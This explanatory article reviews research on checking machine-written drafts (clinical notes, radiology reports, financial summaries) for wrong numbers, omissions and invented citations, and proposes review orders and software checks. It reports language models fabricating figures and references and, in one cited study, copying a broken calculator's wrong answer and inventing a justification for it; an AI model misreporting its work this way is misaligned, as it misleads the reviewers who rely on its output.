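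The template makes the comparison harder to interpret because it is also a draft that needs correcting. If a patient has fluid around the lungs, the template's "no pleural effusion" is false until the radiologist changes it. So a machine-written draft might start with fewer false statements than the template, even with a planted error. A comparison with reports that radiologists write from scratch would show more clearly how drafts affect accuracy.

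The reporting program also highlighted every abnormal finding in the radiology draft, whether or not it was real. This should help a reader catch an invented finding, but it doesn't help with a missed one, because a missed effusion appears as "no pleural effusion" in ordinary text.

Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, a company that one of them co-founded. The team describes the study as a pilot and calls for a large trial with real drafts. A trial that plants errors could use *ReXErr* (2024), a method developed with radiologists for adding plausible errors of the kinds that software and people make. Such a trial would need to report sensitivity separately for wrong measurements, wrong sides, invented findings and missed findings.

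In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies of software that writes medical imaging reports and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They had hoped to combine the results but couldn't, because no two studies measured the same clinically useful outcome in a compatible way.

Some results are promising. In one study of chest X-rays, experts accepted 70.5% of the software's reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The software missed findings slightly more often than radiologists did (18.5% compared with 17.8%). In another study, experts rated machine-written reports as equal to or better than radiologists' reports in 78% of cases from one dataset and 56% from another, although some still contained clinically significant errors. An expert's preference doesn't show whether a report is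 safe to sign, because a reader may prefer the clearer of two reports even if it omits a small fracture.

### A review order for one report

A reviewer with one report to sign could make six separate checks. Nobody has tested this order. It starts with errors that the reviewer can settle by comparing two entries and ends with those that need more thought. Here is an invented visit note with one error of each kind:

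| Check | In the draft | In the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Numbers | Creatinine 98 µmol/L | 89 µmol/L |
| 2. Units | Methotrexate 15 mg a day | 15 mg a week |
| 3. Side of the body | Left knee swollen | Right knee swollen |
| 4. Dates | Scan on 3 June | 30 June |
| 5. Negations | No fever | Fever for two days |
| 6. Omissions | Nothing about allergies | Allergic to penicillin |

Clinicians should compare each number with the source, side by side if possible, because transposed values such as 98 and 89 can both look reasonable. They should also check each drug's name together with its dose. In one of Zhou and colleagues' notes, the software changed Rapamune, which suppresses the immune system, to verapamil, a heart drug, but left the dose at 4 mg.

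Units need a second look because the digits in a draft may match the source even when the unit is wrong. The same is true of how often the patient takes a drug and whether they take it only "as needed". People who take methotrexate for arthritis take it once a week, and taking the same dose every day can be fatal.

In most sentences that mention a side of the body, "left" and "right" are equally plausible, so reviewers can only tell which is correct by checking the source. There is little evidence on how often they miss left-right errors. Zhou and colleagues had no category for body location and later regretted it.

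Clinicians should check the year in a date as well as the day, since the software in the same study turned 10/10/2016 into 10/10/2000. A correct result from an earlier admission can also mislead if the draft presents it as new.

Searching a draft for "no" and "not" misses negations that were left out, so the positive findings need checking too. Some negations are also part of a word. In one note, "inadequate evaluation" to rule out a tumour became "adequate evaluation", and in another, a patient who "disagreed" with a recommendation became one who "did agree".

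Clinicians can find omissions by starting from the source and checking that each important item appears in the draft. One of the dictated notes left out three of a patient's four allergies, and the one that remained made the list look complete. It may help clinicians to list what the report must contain before they open the draft, while the consultation or image is fresh and before the draft can influence their judgment. The list also makes the last check quicker.

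A reviewer who runs out of time will skip the last check, the one for omissions. This is a serious weakness for visit notes, because most of their errors are omissions. The order suits patient messages even less. The first five checks would catch only one of the four errors in Biro's experiment, the misspelled drug name. The blood clot and the ketoacidosis are omissions, so for messages it makes more sense to begin with the last check, by reading what the patient wrote and deciding what the reply needs. The outdated vaccination advice could pass all six checks, because a reviewer would have to compare it with current guidance rather than with the patient's record.

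## Reviewing financial and engineering reports

The source for a financial summary can take more than an hour to read. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise the management discussion sections of 1,000 annual reports by US companies. These sections averaged about 17,500 words and 488 numbers, 303 of which appeared only in tables. Summaries by Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, averaged 230 words and 11.6 numbers.

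Many numbers in a summary don't appear in the source because the writer rounded or calculated them. This was true of about 24% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries. In summaries by the slightly older Claude 2.0, 86% of such numbers came from simple operations such as rounding, subtracting or calculating a growth rate. So a reviewer who can't find a number in the source can't assume it is wrong, and has to find the figures behind it and redo the calculation.

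Even finding a figure in a long report is difficult. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that people answered questions about company reports correctly 82.8% of the time. Cash-flow figures caused trouble because their tables often run over several pages, and a keyword search may find only half of a table, without its header or footnote. The participants worked in good conditions, so analysts with a deadline would probably do worse. But they were answering questions rather than checking a draft, so the roughly 17% they got wrong does not measure how often reviewers miss errors.

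### Four kinds of wrong number

Cao and colleagues checked the numbers in some of the summaries by hand and sorted the errors into four types. The examples below are theirs, except for the rounding example, which is invented.

| Type | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated number | Net income of $39 million in 2018 and $33 million in 2017 | No such figures |
| Arithmetic error | $600 million in unsecured term loans | Loans of $300 million and $250 million, or $550 million in total |
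| Rounding error | Legal costs of $12 million | $12.6 million |
| Wrong context | $75 million in debt | $75 million in profit |

They found errors in 6.5% of the numbers generated by Claude 2.0, 4.0% of those by Claude 2.1 and 5.7% of those by GPT-4. Wrong context was the most common type of error for all three models and made up about half of the classified errors. For two of the models, the rates for the four error types add up to less than the total error rate, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

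One person checked summaries of 20 reports for each model, and at least one judgment is debatable. Cao and colleagues' main example of wrong context is a summary that said subscriptions "represented 89% of 2018 revenue". The source gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary looks correct.

These rates are now out of date, and there seems to be no comparable count for the leading models of 2026. More recent results suggest that errors depend heavily on the task. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which top models got 95.6% of simple lookups right but almost no calculations with several variables. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the result for calculations is probably out of date too. Still, it makes sense for a reviewer with little time to check the calculated figures before the copied ones.

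### The right number from the wrong year

Wrong-context errors are hard to catch because the number really is in the source. Suppose a company reports these results (all invented):

| $ million | Quarter to June 2026 | Quarter to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412 | 385 |
| Industrial division revenue | 168 | 154 |
| Operating profit | 53.6 | 46.2 |
| Cash at end of quarter | 96 | 91 |

A language model then drafts this paragraph for the quarterly report:

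> Revenue rose 7% to $412 million in the second quarter of 2026, from $385 million a year earlier. The industrial division contributed $168 million. Operating profit was $46.2 million, and the company ended the quarter with $96 million in cash.

| In the draft | Does a search find it? | What it is in the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | No | (412 − 385) / 385 = 7.0% | Correct |
| $412 million | Yes | Revenue, 2026 | Correct |
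| $385 million | Yes | Revenue, 2025 | Correct |
| $168 million | Yes | Industrial division revenue, 2026 | Correct |
| $46.2 million | Yes | Operating profit, 2025 | Wrong year |
| $96 million | Yes | Cash, June 2026 | Correct |

A reviewer who only searches for each number will approve the one error and question the 7%, which is correct. Operating profit rose by 16%, but anyone who compares this paragraph with last year's report will think it didn't grow.

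Results often change only slightly from one year to the next, so a figure from the wrong year is often close to the correct one. Here it is 14% too low and doesn't look odd. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the row, column and unit as well as the digits. Cao and colleagues' method would also work. For each number in a summary, they collected every source sentence containing the same value and compared the contexts.

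Redoing the arithmetic doesn't catch every error. In an example from *FRED* (2025), which classifies errors in financial text, three amounts are correctly added to get $576.2 million, but the years 2010 and 2019 are mixed up.

The master's thesis *Investigating Scoping Errors in Open-Domain Numerical Reasoning* (Smink, 2026) studied numbers that a model had attached to the wrong subject, period, unit, population or condition. When models answered financial questions, 26.8% of their reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before its answer) contained such an error. Human annotators thought 81.8% of these errors contributed to a wrong answer. The models were small and nobody had edited their working, so finished reports by better models should contain fewer of these errors.

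The same thing can happen in an engineering report. Suppose a steel beam can withstand a stress of 250 megapascals (MPa). Wind alone produces 125 MPa, and wind with snow produces 180 MPa. The safety factor is strength divided by stress, so it is 2.0 for wind alone and about 1.4 for wind with snow. If a draft gives a safety factor of 2.0 for wind with snow, a reviewer who recalculates 250/125 will find the arithmetic correct and may not notice that 125 MPa is the stress from wind alone. Researchers don't seem to have tested how well people review machine-written engineering reports, so any advice on reviewing them comes from finance and other fields.

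### What annotators caught and a detector missed

*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) sorts unsupported financial claims by how hard they are to detect. Li and Liu gave versions of a small open model extra training on financial material and had each version summarise 240 passages. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts, so any absolute amount in their summaries had to be invented. An automatic detector then checked the summaries for three kinds of error.

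Two people independently checked the summaries of 50 of the passages. The last column shows how many errors the detector missed among those that both people had marked.

| Kind of error | Example | What detection requires | Missed by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | Finding currency symbols next to numbers | 1 of 88 (1.1%) |
| Amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | Comparing the number with the source | 34 of 73 (46.6%) |
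| Claim without an amount | "maintained stable debt levels" | Understanding the claim | 16 of 35 (45.7%) |

The detector missed 34 amounts that lacked a currency, and 32 of them were in summaries of passages that had no amounts. In the full experiment, it had reported no errors of this kind for such passages, so a team that relied on it alone would have concluded that the models never made these errors there. Some of the 34 may not be separate errors, because the two annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" was a second error.

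The annotators also agreed less about the errors that were harder for software to detect. Kappa was 0.88 for amounts with a currency, 0.66 for amounts without one and 0.45 for claims without an amount. This fits the idea that the same errors are hard for people and software, but the study can't show how many errors people miss, because the answer key comes from the annotators' own marks. The key also leaves out the cases they disagreed about, which were probably among the hardest.

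Li and Liu also did not focus on numbers used in the wrong context. They acknowledge that their detector could miss an invented value that happens to match an unrelated number in the source.

The two main retrained versions wrote an unsupported currency amount in 82.5% and 90.8% of their summaries (the paper's abstract gives 98% for the second). The original model's rate was 5.4%, and most of those cases seem to have been false alarms. These figures apply to a small model with particular extra training, not to the leading models of 2026.

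The pattern of errors is more useful to a reviewer than their rate. The retrained models had memorised certain figures and used them for unrelated companies. One wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. When the source said that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, the other gave a plausible 13%. A reviewer who read one summary might accept an operating cash flow of USD 1011 million, but would become suspicious after seeing the same figure for five companies. Comparing drafts with each other, as well as with their sources, can therefore help reviewers catch these errors.

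### Seeded errors in spreadsheets

There is much more research on how well people find errors in spreadsheets. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. In one experiment with 14 errors, experienced spreadsheet developers found three of the errors less than 10% of the time, and even the simplest errors less than 60% of the time.

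In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet of payroll costs, office expenses and projections, then asked 13 professionals and 34 accounting and finance students to correct any they found.

| Type of error | Planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |
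| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for an ineligible employee | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry, such as a negative value | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

Participants probably scored low on clerical errors because most professionals thought such errors were irrelevant to the task. In an earlier experiment with a similar spreadsheet, the researchers told students to expect spelling errors, and the students found 66% of them.

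One error closely resembled a miscopied number. A formula warned when spending exceeded 7,000, but a note on the spreadsheet gave the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals and 58% of the students corrected it. With 13 professionals, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. Most of the professionals left the tenfold error in place, although nearly all of them had looked at the formula twice. Those who corrected it spent an average of 14 seconds on their first look at the formula, and the others spent only slightly less.

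These are correction rates, and people sometimes notice an error but fail to fix it. For another faulty formula, 38% of the professionals corrected the error and 46% noticed it but corrected it wrongly. A reviewer can make the same mistake with a draft, for example by replacing a figure from the wrong year with one from the wrong division.

Groups find more errors than individuals, but not as many as we might expect. Bishop and McDaid combined the students' results in every possible group of three and found that a group would have corrected 81% of the errors on average. If the students' misses had been unrelated, a group would have corrected about 93% ($1 - 0.42^3$), so the students must have tended to miss the same errors. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that in a 1999 experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the errors and groups of three found 83%. Groups would have found 95% if their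 members' misses had been unrelated. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) adds that nearly all of the groups' gain came from the types of error that individuals found hardest.

It is less clear whether experience helps. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which participants found 56% of the errors. Qualified accountants did slightly better than business students, but people with more spreadsheet experience did no better than those with less. In Bishop and McDaid's study, however, professionals outperformed students on formulas. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the 1993 result may differ because participants rated their own experience.

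Panko also concludes that people who build spreadsheets are far too confident in them. He thinks this is because they remember the errors they fixed but don't know how many remain. Since this is confidence in a whole spreadsheet, we can't infer from it how sure inspectors were about each wrong value they accepted.

### How far the spreadsheet results apply to prose

Calculated figures may be harder to check in prose than in a spreadsheet, which shows how each number was calculated and not only the result. In the beam example, a spreadsheet formula would point to the cell for wind alone, and an inspector could see that it was the wrong cell. Someone reading the sentence has to guess which stress the writer used.

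Copied figures should be easier to check, because the reviewer can compare them with a source. Most of the errors in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet were in formulas, where inspectors had to work out what the calculation should have been. But some inspectors had more time for each item than a reviewer is likely to get. Students in Panko's 1999 experiment spent about 45 minutes on a spreadsheet with some 20 different formulas.

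The participants also knew they were looking for errors, and there were many to find, whereas a good system's reports would contain few. Proofreading research does involve prose, and Panko gives detection rates of 81% for simple spelling errors and 66% for harder ones. But readers need a source to spot a figure from the wrong year, whereas they can spot many spelling errors without one.

People who looked at more of the spreadsheet corrected more of the errors, and this is the result most likely to carry over. In Bishop and McDaid's data, the number of cells a person inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of errors they corrected. This may be partly because careful people inspect more cells and also examine each one better.

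Spreadsheets also matter to reviewers because reports often take their figures from them. Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors and other inspectors examined intensively, and 94% of them contained errors. A report can reproduce such a spreadsheet's figures accurately and still give a wrong total.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the 237-page final report on its website in July 2025. The report included references to academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025).

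The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released some of its correspondence, which gives more detail about the report's citation errors. The report attributed two non-existent works to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, citing one of them on five pages, and cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that also appears not to exist. It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about software design. The person who complained said the article actually argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

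That person was Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University. He told the Associated Press that he knew at once something was wrong, because he had never heard of Crawford's supposed book and it was outside her field. The title probably looked fine to people without his knowledge of the field, since Crawford did write a book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. The department found out on 22 August, when a journalist sent it questions.

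Deloitte told the government that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The correspondence doesn't describe what Deloitte checked before it delivered the report. Evidently nobody had looked up every cited work or compared the case summary closely with the judgment. A team under Deloitte's chief risk officer did a full review after the complaint, then corrected the citations and the case summary. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The department asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

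Deloitte's listed corrections included no figures, so the case is not evidence of how often reviewers miss wrong numbers. But the Carney citation resembles the operating profit in the quarterly report. A reviewer who only confirmed that the article existed and corrected its title would have left a real source cited for a claim it may not support.

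## Source links, recalculation and automatic checkers

Looking up every reference and number in a report like Deloitte's is dull work, but software can do part of it. Reviewers can follow links from the text to its source, enter each value a second time, run a program that recalculates figures, or use a language model to look for errors. These aids catch different mistakes, and they can also change how carefully a reviewer reads everything else.

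### Links that insert the value

With SymGen, the tool that Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested, a language model names data fields instead of writing their values. For the quarterly results in the previous section, it might write:

> Operating profit was `operating_profit.q2_2026`, up from `operating_profit.q2_2025`.

A program then looks up both fields and prints "$53.6 million" and "$46.2 million". The model can also specify a calculation, such as adding the scores from two quarters to get the half-time score. The program does the arithmetic and keeps a link to each quarter's score.

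The researchers tried two ways of getting a model to do this. The model either wrote field names from the start, or wrote ordinary text first and then replaced the values with field names. The second way requires the model to generate about twice as much text, and only GPT-4 did it reliably.

Symbolic references prevent miscopied digits. The report can't give Stephen Curry 38 points instead of 37 unless the model names a field that contains 38. But the program only checks that the field exists, so several other errors get through:

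| What goes wrong | Example | Does the program notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The field doesn't exist | The text reads "Operating profit was undefined" | Yes |
| Wrong field, wrong value | The 2025 profit in a sentence about 2026 | No |
| Wrong field, right value | "7 rebounds" linked to the player's assists, which are also 7 | No |
| Right field, wrong words | "Operating profit fell to $53.6 million" | No |
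| No field | The model types a number itself | No |

A correct value from the wrong field can cause errors later, even though the sentence about rebounds is true. A reviewer who follows the link will see the wrong label and may change a correct number. If somebody later changes the assists to 8 and runs the program again, the report will show 8 rebounds for the player.

References to the wrong field were rare in the SymGen tests. Three of the researchers checked the references in reports on 20 basketball games and judged 99.8% of GPT-3.5's and 99.5% of GPT-4's to be correct. At these rates, if errors are independent, between 9% and 18% of reports with 40 references would contain at least one wrong reference.

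The evidence is weaker that references make the text as a whole more faithful. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists from data that sometimes contradicted their real biographies, then tested whether the obituaries gave the right answers to questions about the data. With references, 71.8% of answers were right, compared with 69.1% without. When the model had two examples to follow, 78.6% were right with references and 79.3% without. Some answers were wrong only because the obituary left the fact out.

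Systems can also add links to a finished answer, but the links' accuracy depends on how well the program reads the source. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks answers about company filings. When the software hadn't kept track of rows and columns, 23% of links to table cells pointed to the wrong place. In a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts strongly preferred links to a single cell over links to a paragraph, and said they could check a figure in seconds instead of minutes.

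Speed seems to be the main benefit for reviewers, since links didn't help people find more errors in the SymGen experiment.

### Entering the value again

A person who checks by eye looks at two values and decides whether they match. In double entry, someone types each value from the source a second time, without looking at the first entry, and a program compares the two entries.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to double entry, checking by eye, or a single entry with no check. After training, each student entered 30 data sheets. Those who checked by eye made about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry, and did not do significantly better than those who didn't check. Fewer than one error in a thousand was a blank or a value outside the allowed range, so a program that checked only for impossible values would have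 caught almost none of them.

In real projects, the advantage of double entry is smaller on average, and results vary a lot. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (2023), which combines results from many studies, found between 4 and 650 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and between 4 and 33 with double entry. The best single entry was as accurate as the best double entry, but the worst single entry had about 20 times as many errors as the worst double entry. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* found that double entry, whether by one person twice or two people once each, works better than reading aloud or checking by eye. In the four drug trials it examines, however, correcting the entry errors had little effect on the conclusions.

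A reviewer could use the same method on a machine-written report. The software would hide the number in "Operating profit was $46.2 million in the second quarter of 2026", and the reviewer would find the figure in the accounts and type it in. If they typed 53.6, the software would report a mismatch. The reviewer couldn't accept the hidden number just because it looked plausible, and the software would flag even a difference of one. Researchers do not seem to have tested this on machine-written reports.

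Double entry fails when the reviewer makes the same mistake as the software. This is unlikely with a typing slip, but quite possible when two columns are easy to confuse. If the reviewer also reads the 2025 column, both entries will be 46.2 and the program will find nothing wrong. The method also takes at least as long as looking up every value, about eight minutes for the 40-value report described earlier. It works only for things a person can type in, so it won't catch a misleading comparison or a missing diagnosis.

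Hospitals have long used a similar safeguard for high-risk drugs, in which a second nurse checks the first nurse's work. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues planted two errors in a simulated task. Even with a double check, 67% of nurses missed a wrong dose for the patient's weight, compared with 91% with a single check. No nurses missed a wrong vial with a double check, compared with 46% with a single check. The trial was small, and the difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance.

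Double checks in hospital wards are often less independent than the rules intend. Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving drugs to children in hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2021). Nearly all the required double checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer. Primed checks did not reduce errors compared with a single check. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a draft is in a similar position.

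### Recalculating every number

A program can compare every number with the source without getting tired or expecting them all to be correct. It needs to take these steps:

1. Extract each number with its unit and its referent, meaning what it measures, for whom and for which period.
2. Find the source field with the same referent, and convert the units if they differ.
3. If no field fits, choose a formula, find its inputs in the source and calculate the value.
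4. Apply the tolerance rule to the difference.
5. Record a match, a mismatch or "could not check".

Suppose a draft of the quarterly report contains this sentence:

> Operating profit rose 14% to $53.6 million in the second quarter of 2026, from $46.2 million a year earlier.

| Number and unit | Referent | Value from the source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Growth in operating profit, Q2 2025 to Q2 2026 | (53.6 − 46.2) / 46.2 = 16.0% | Mismatch |
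| $53.6 million | Operating profit, Q2 2026 | $53.6 million | Match |
| $46.2 million | Operating profit, Q2 2025 | $46.2 million | Match |

The writer probably divided the increase of $7.4 million by the 2026 profit instead of the 2025 profit, which gives 13.8%. A reviewer who found both profits in the accounts might still accept 14%, because it looks as reasonable as 16%.

In the first step, which is the hardest, the program must work out that "a year earlier" means the second quarter of 2025 and that "14%" describes operating profit. If it leaves out the period, it will accept $46.2 million as the profit for 2026, just as a keyword search would. If it attaches the 14% to revenue, it will compare the 14% with 7.0% and give the right verdict for the wrong reason.

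Guo and colleagues use a version of this method. Their system extracts the value, unit, period and company from each claim and compares them with table cells. For calculated figures, it chooses from 47 financial formulas, finds the inputs and allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding. They don't specify whether this means 0.5 percentage points or 0.5% of the value. A report that rounds growth of 1.4% to 1% would pass only under the first reading. The rounding rule described earlier avoids this problem because it depends on how many digits the report gives.

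In one test on 200 calculated claims, their system caught every error, while a general fact-checking method that did no recalculation caught 57%. That result is hard to reconcile with their main test, in which the system's F1 score for calculated claims was 90.2%. Still, the comparison suggests that a checker for financial reports needs to do arithmetic.

Even simple rules can help people find errors. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compares electronic checks of questionnaire data with checks of a random sample. The random checks found one wrong age in 800 questionnaires, and the electronic checks found 11 in 416. Reviewers who follow such a program therefore see errors about 20 times as often, which may help them stay alert. But the rule for age at marriage also produced many false alarms.

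Recalculation can't find an omission, because there is no number to extract. It also passes a report that accurately copies a wrong value from its source. When a program returns "could not check", a reviewer should look the value up, since a program that counted such values as correct without flagging them would be worse than no program.

### Language models and radiologists

Language models can also look for errors that are hard to write rules for, such as a conclusion that contradicts the findings. In 2026 two research teams in China compared models with radiologists at this task, using X-ray, CT and MRI reports.

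*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 reports, with 64 errors planted in 50 of them. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 300 reports with 335 real errors. The models were DeepSeek-R1, which had six example reports to learn from, and Qwen3.

| | Shen and colleagues: errors found | Wang and colleagues: errors found and correctly classified |
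|---|---|---|
| Language model | 84% | 96% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 84% and 94% | 67% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 69% and 70% | 53% |
| Least experienced radiologists | 52% and 53% | 45% |
| Model's time per report | 81–92 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Radiologists' time per report | 109–193 seconds | 56–68 seconds |
| False alarms | Model 5% of reports, radiologists 2–5% | No comparison |

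Experience helped the radiologists in both experiments. The models did better than the least experienced radiologists, but only Qwen3 beat the most experienced one.

Qwen3's lead may look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the reader also put it in the correct one of five categories. A radiologist who noticed a contradiction but classified it as an omission got no credit, so the 45% is not a detection rate. Because all 300 reports contained errors, the experiment couldn't compare false alarms. On the full set of 95,582 reports, of which 4.6% contained errors, Qwen3 wrongly flagged only about 1% of the correct ones, and 90% of its flags were right.

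DeepSeek-R1 did worse in routine use than in the test. It flagged 207 of 800 unreviewed emergency reports, and senior radiologists confirmed only 117 of these, or 57%. The other 90 flags were false alarms, which made up 11% of all the reports, compared with 5% in the test. Shen and colleagues thought that 17 of the 90 might still have improved the report. They estimate that 14.6% of the reports contained errors, but this counts only the errors that the model found.

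The results also depend on the instructions. Without the six examples, DeepSeek-R1 found only 61% of the planted errors, fewer than the moderately experienced radiologists who worked under the same conditions (66% and 69%).

In both experiments, people had written the reports, and neither the models nor the radiologists could see the images. They could catch a mismatch between "1.2 cm" in the findings and "1.2 mm" in the conclusion. But if a report gives 38 mm in both places and the scan shows 37 mm, nobody could find the error from the text. These experiments therefore measure proofreading, which is only part of checking a report against its source.

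*RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital's daily use of a smaller language model, combined with rules, to check radiology reports. A few seconds after a radiologist submits a report, the program warns of any problem it finds, such as a mention of a prostate in a report on a woman. In a test on 1,000 reports, it found 437 of 506 errors, including 34 of 40 wrong units, and raised 58 false alarms. After the hospital introduced it, the share of reports with errors fell from 4.19% to 0.85%.

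Other changes at the hospital may have contributed to this large fall, since the researchers compared two different periods. The 1.4 million reports were too many to read by hand, so software probably did much of the counting. If the program helped to count the errors, those it can't detect would be missing from both figures. The 1,000 test reports can't have been typical, because they contained 40 wrong units, while Pan and colleagues counted only 117 in the 571,264 reports from before the change.

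### Near-correct values and false alarms

Guo and colleagues' checker found 90.2% of wrong claims overall, but 71.4% in a test on 50 claims with a wrong value within 5% of the truth. Most of the errors it missed were differences of up to 0.3 percentage points, or amounts of money within 2% of the correct figure.

The 71.4% is a rough estimate. It doesn't match a whole number of claims out of 50, though 35 out of 49 would fit. The paper gives a margin of 6.3 points, which looks like one standard error. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be between 58% and 82%.

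A language model can overlook a small difference between numbers because it doesn't necessarily subtract one from the other. It checks whether the source supports the sentence, and "$4.7 billion" and "$4.8 billion" appear in almost identical sentences.

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, found something similar when they gave language models wrong answers from a broken calculator. How often the models rejected a wrong answer depended more on how many characters differed from the right answer than on how far apart the numbers were. So when the right answer is 120, a model may find 119 easier to reject than 128, although 119 is closer. The models rejected far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million. They also often copied the calculator's wrong answer and invented a justification for it. Newer models are much better at arithmetic, but a team should still test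 its checker on single-digit errors in long numbers.

One remedy is to have a program measure the difference directly. Guo and colleagues report that numerical tolerance thresholds catch 89% of near-correct values but increase the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points, from a starting rate of 6.1%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many values are wrong. Suppose 1,000 reports have 40 values each, 1% of the values are wrong, and all the wrong ones are nearly correct:

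| | Without thresholds | With thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values flagged, out of 400 | 286 | 356 |
| Correct values flagged, out of 39,600 | 2,416 | 5,702 |
| Share of flags that are right | 11% | 6% |

The thresholds find 70 more errors but add nearly 3,300 false alarms, or 47 for each extra error. If 20% of the values were wrong, about the rate for numerical claims in Guo and colleagues' test data, there would be about two false alarms for each extra error. A threshold that works well on a test set with many errors could therefore become a nuisance when the system being checked makes few errors.

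About half of the checker's original false alarms involved cautious wording, such as "approximately". Another 31% involved figures that a company had later revised, so the source contained both the old and the new value. Written rules for rounding and for choosing between versions would help a team avoid both kinds of false alarm.

In the four-week trial, the analysts reported 27 errors that the checker had missed, from which Guo and colleagues calculate a miss rate of 3.8%. The true rate is probably higher, because the analysts could report only the misses they noticed, and they were probably least likely to notice values that were nearly correct. Guo and colleagues say that people must verify every numerical claim when small errors matter to a decision.

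### Relying on the checker

A checker's mistakes do more damage if people stop checking for themselves. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd workers decide whether claims were true. Some saw search results and others saw a language model's verdict with an explanation. Those who saw explanations worked faster than those who saw search results and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong.

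The researchers then showed people two explanations from the model, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. This reduced the overreliance, but people still did no better than with search results. Seeing search results and an explanation together didn't help either. The participants judged general claims, so the experiment didn't measure how people check numbers against a record. But it suggests that a reviewer needs to see the source value more than an argument about it.

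The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' study gave Qwen3's explanations an average of 4.57 out of 5. Every report in that rating contained errors, so the high score doesn't show whether the radiologists would have noticed when a convincing explanation supported a false alarm. In Guo and colleagues' trial, analysts rejected about 6% of the checker's judgements each week. This steady rate is some evidence that they didn't tire of the alerts, but it isn't evidence that they kept checking claims that had no alert. Guo and colleagues worry that analysts who trust the system will check less.

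The effect of relying on a checker is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the share of errors that the checker flags, $f$ the chance that the reviewer acts on a correct flag, and $u$ the chance that the reviewer finds an error without a flag. Together they catch

$$s = cf + (1-c)\,u$$

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 60% of near-correct values and acts on 95% of correct flags (apart from the 71%, all these figures are invented):

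| Errors the reviewer finds without a flag | Checker flags 71% | Checker flags 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as careful as before | 85% | 74% |
| 30%, half as careful | 76% | 56% |
| None, reads only the flags | 68% | 38% |

A reviewer who would catch 60% of errors alone catches more with the better checker, even if they read only the flags. With the weaker checker, a reviewer who becomes half as careful catches fewer errors than they would alone. A team can find out which case applies by planting errors that the checker is known to miss and counting how many the reviewers find.

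### An order of use

Programs are best at comparing numbers, so they should check every number before a person starts. The reviewer can then concentrate on meaning, omissions and flagged items. Nobody has tested the following order as a whole.

1. Insert copied values through references where the source is structured data. Highlight every number that has no reference.
2. Recalculate or match every number, including the linked ones. List mismatches separately from values that the program couldn't check.
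3. Have the reviewer check for omissions, starting from the source.
4. Have the reviewer read each sentence for meaning and compare it with the labels of the linked fields. Comparisons, negations and time periods need the most attention.
5. Hide the few values that could cause serious harm, such as drug doses or results close to a treatment threshold, and have the reviewer enter them again from the source.
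6. Show the flags from the program and the language model last. For each flag, the reviewer should look at the source before reading the explanation.

The flags come last because a reviewer who sees them first may treat the rest of the draft as already checked. This order takes some extra time, since the reviewer may find a few errors that the software has already flagged. It also lets the team estimate the total number of errors with the capture–recapture formula, because the reviewer and the software search separately.

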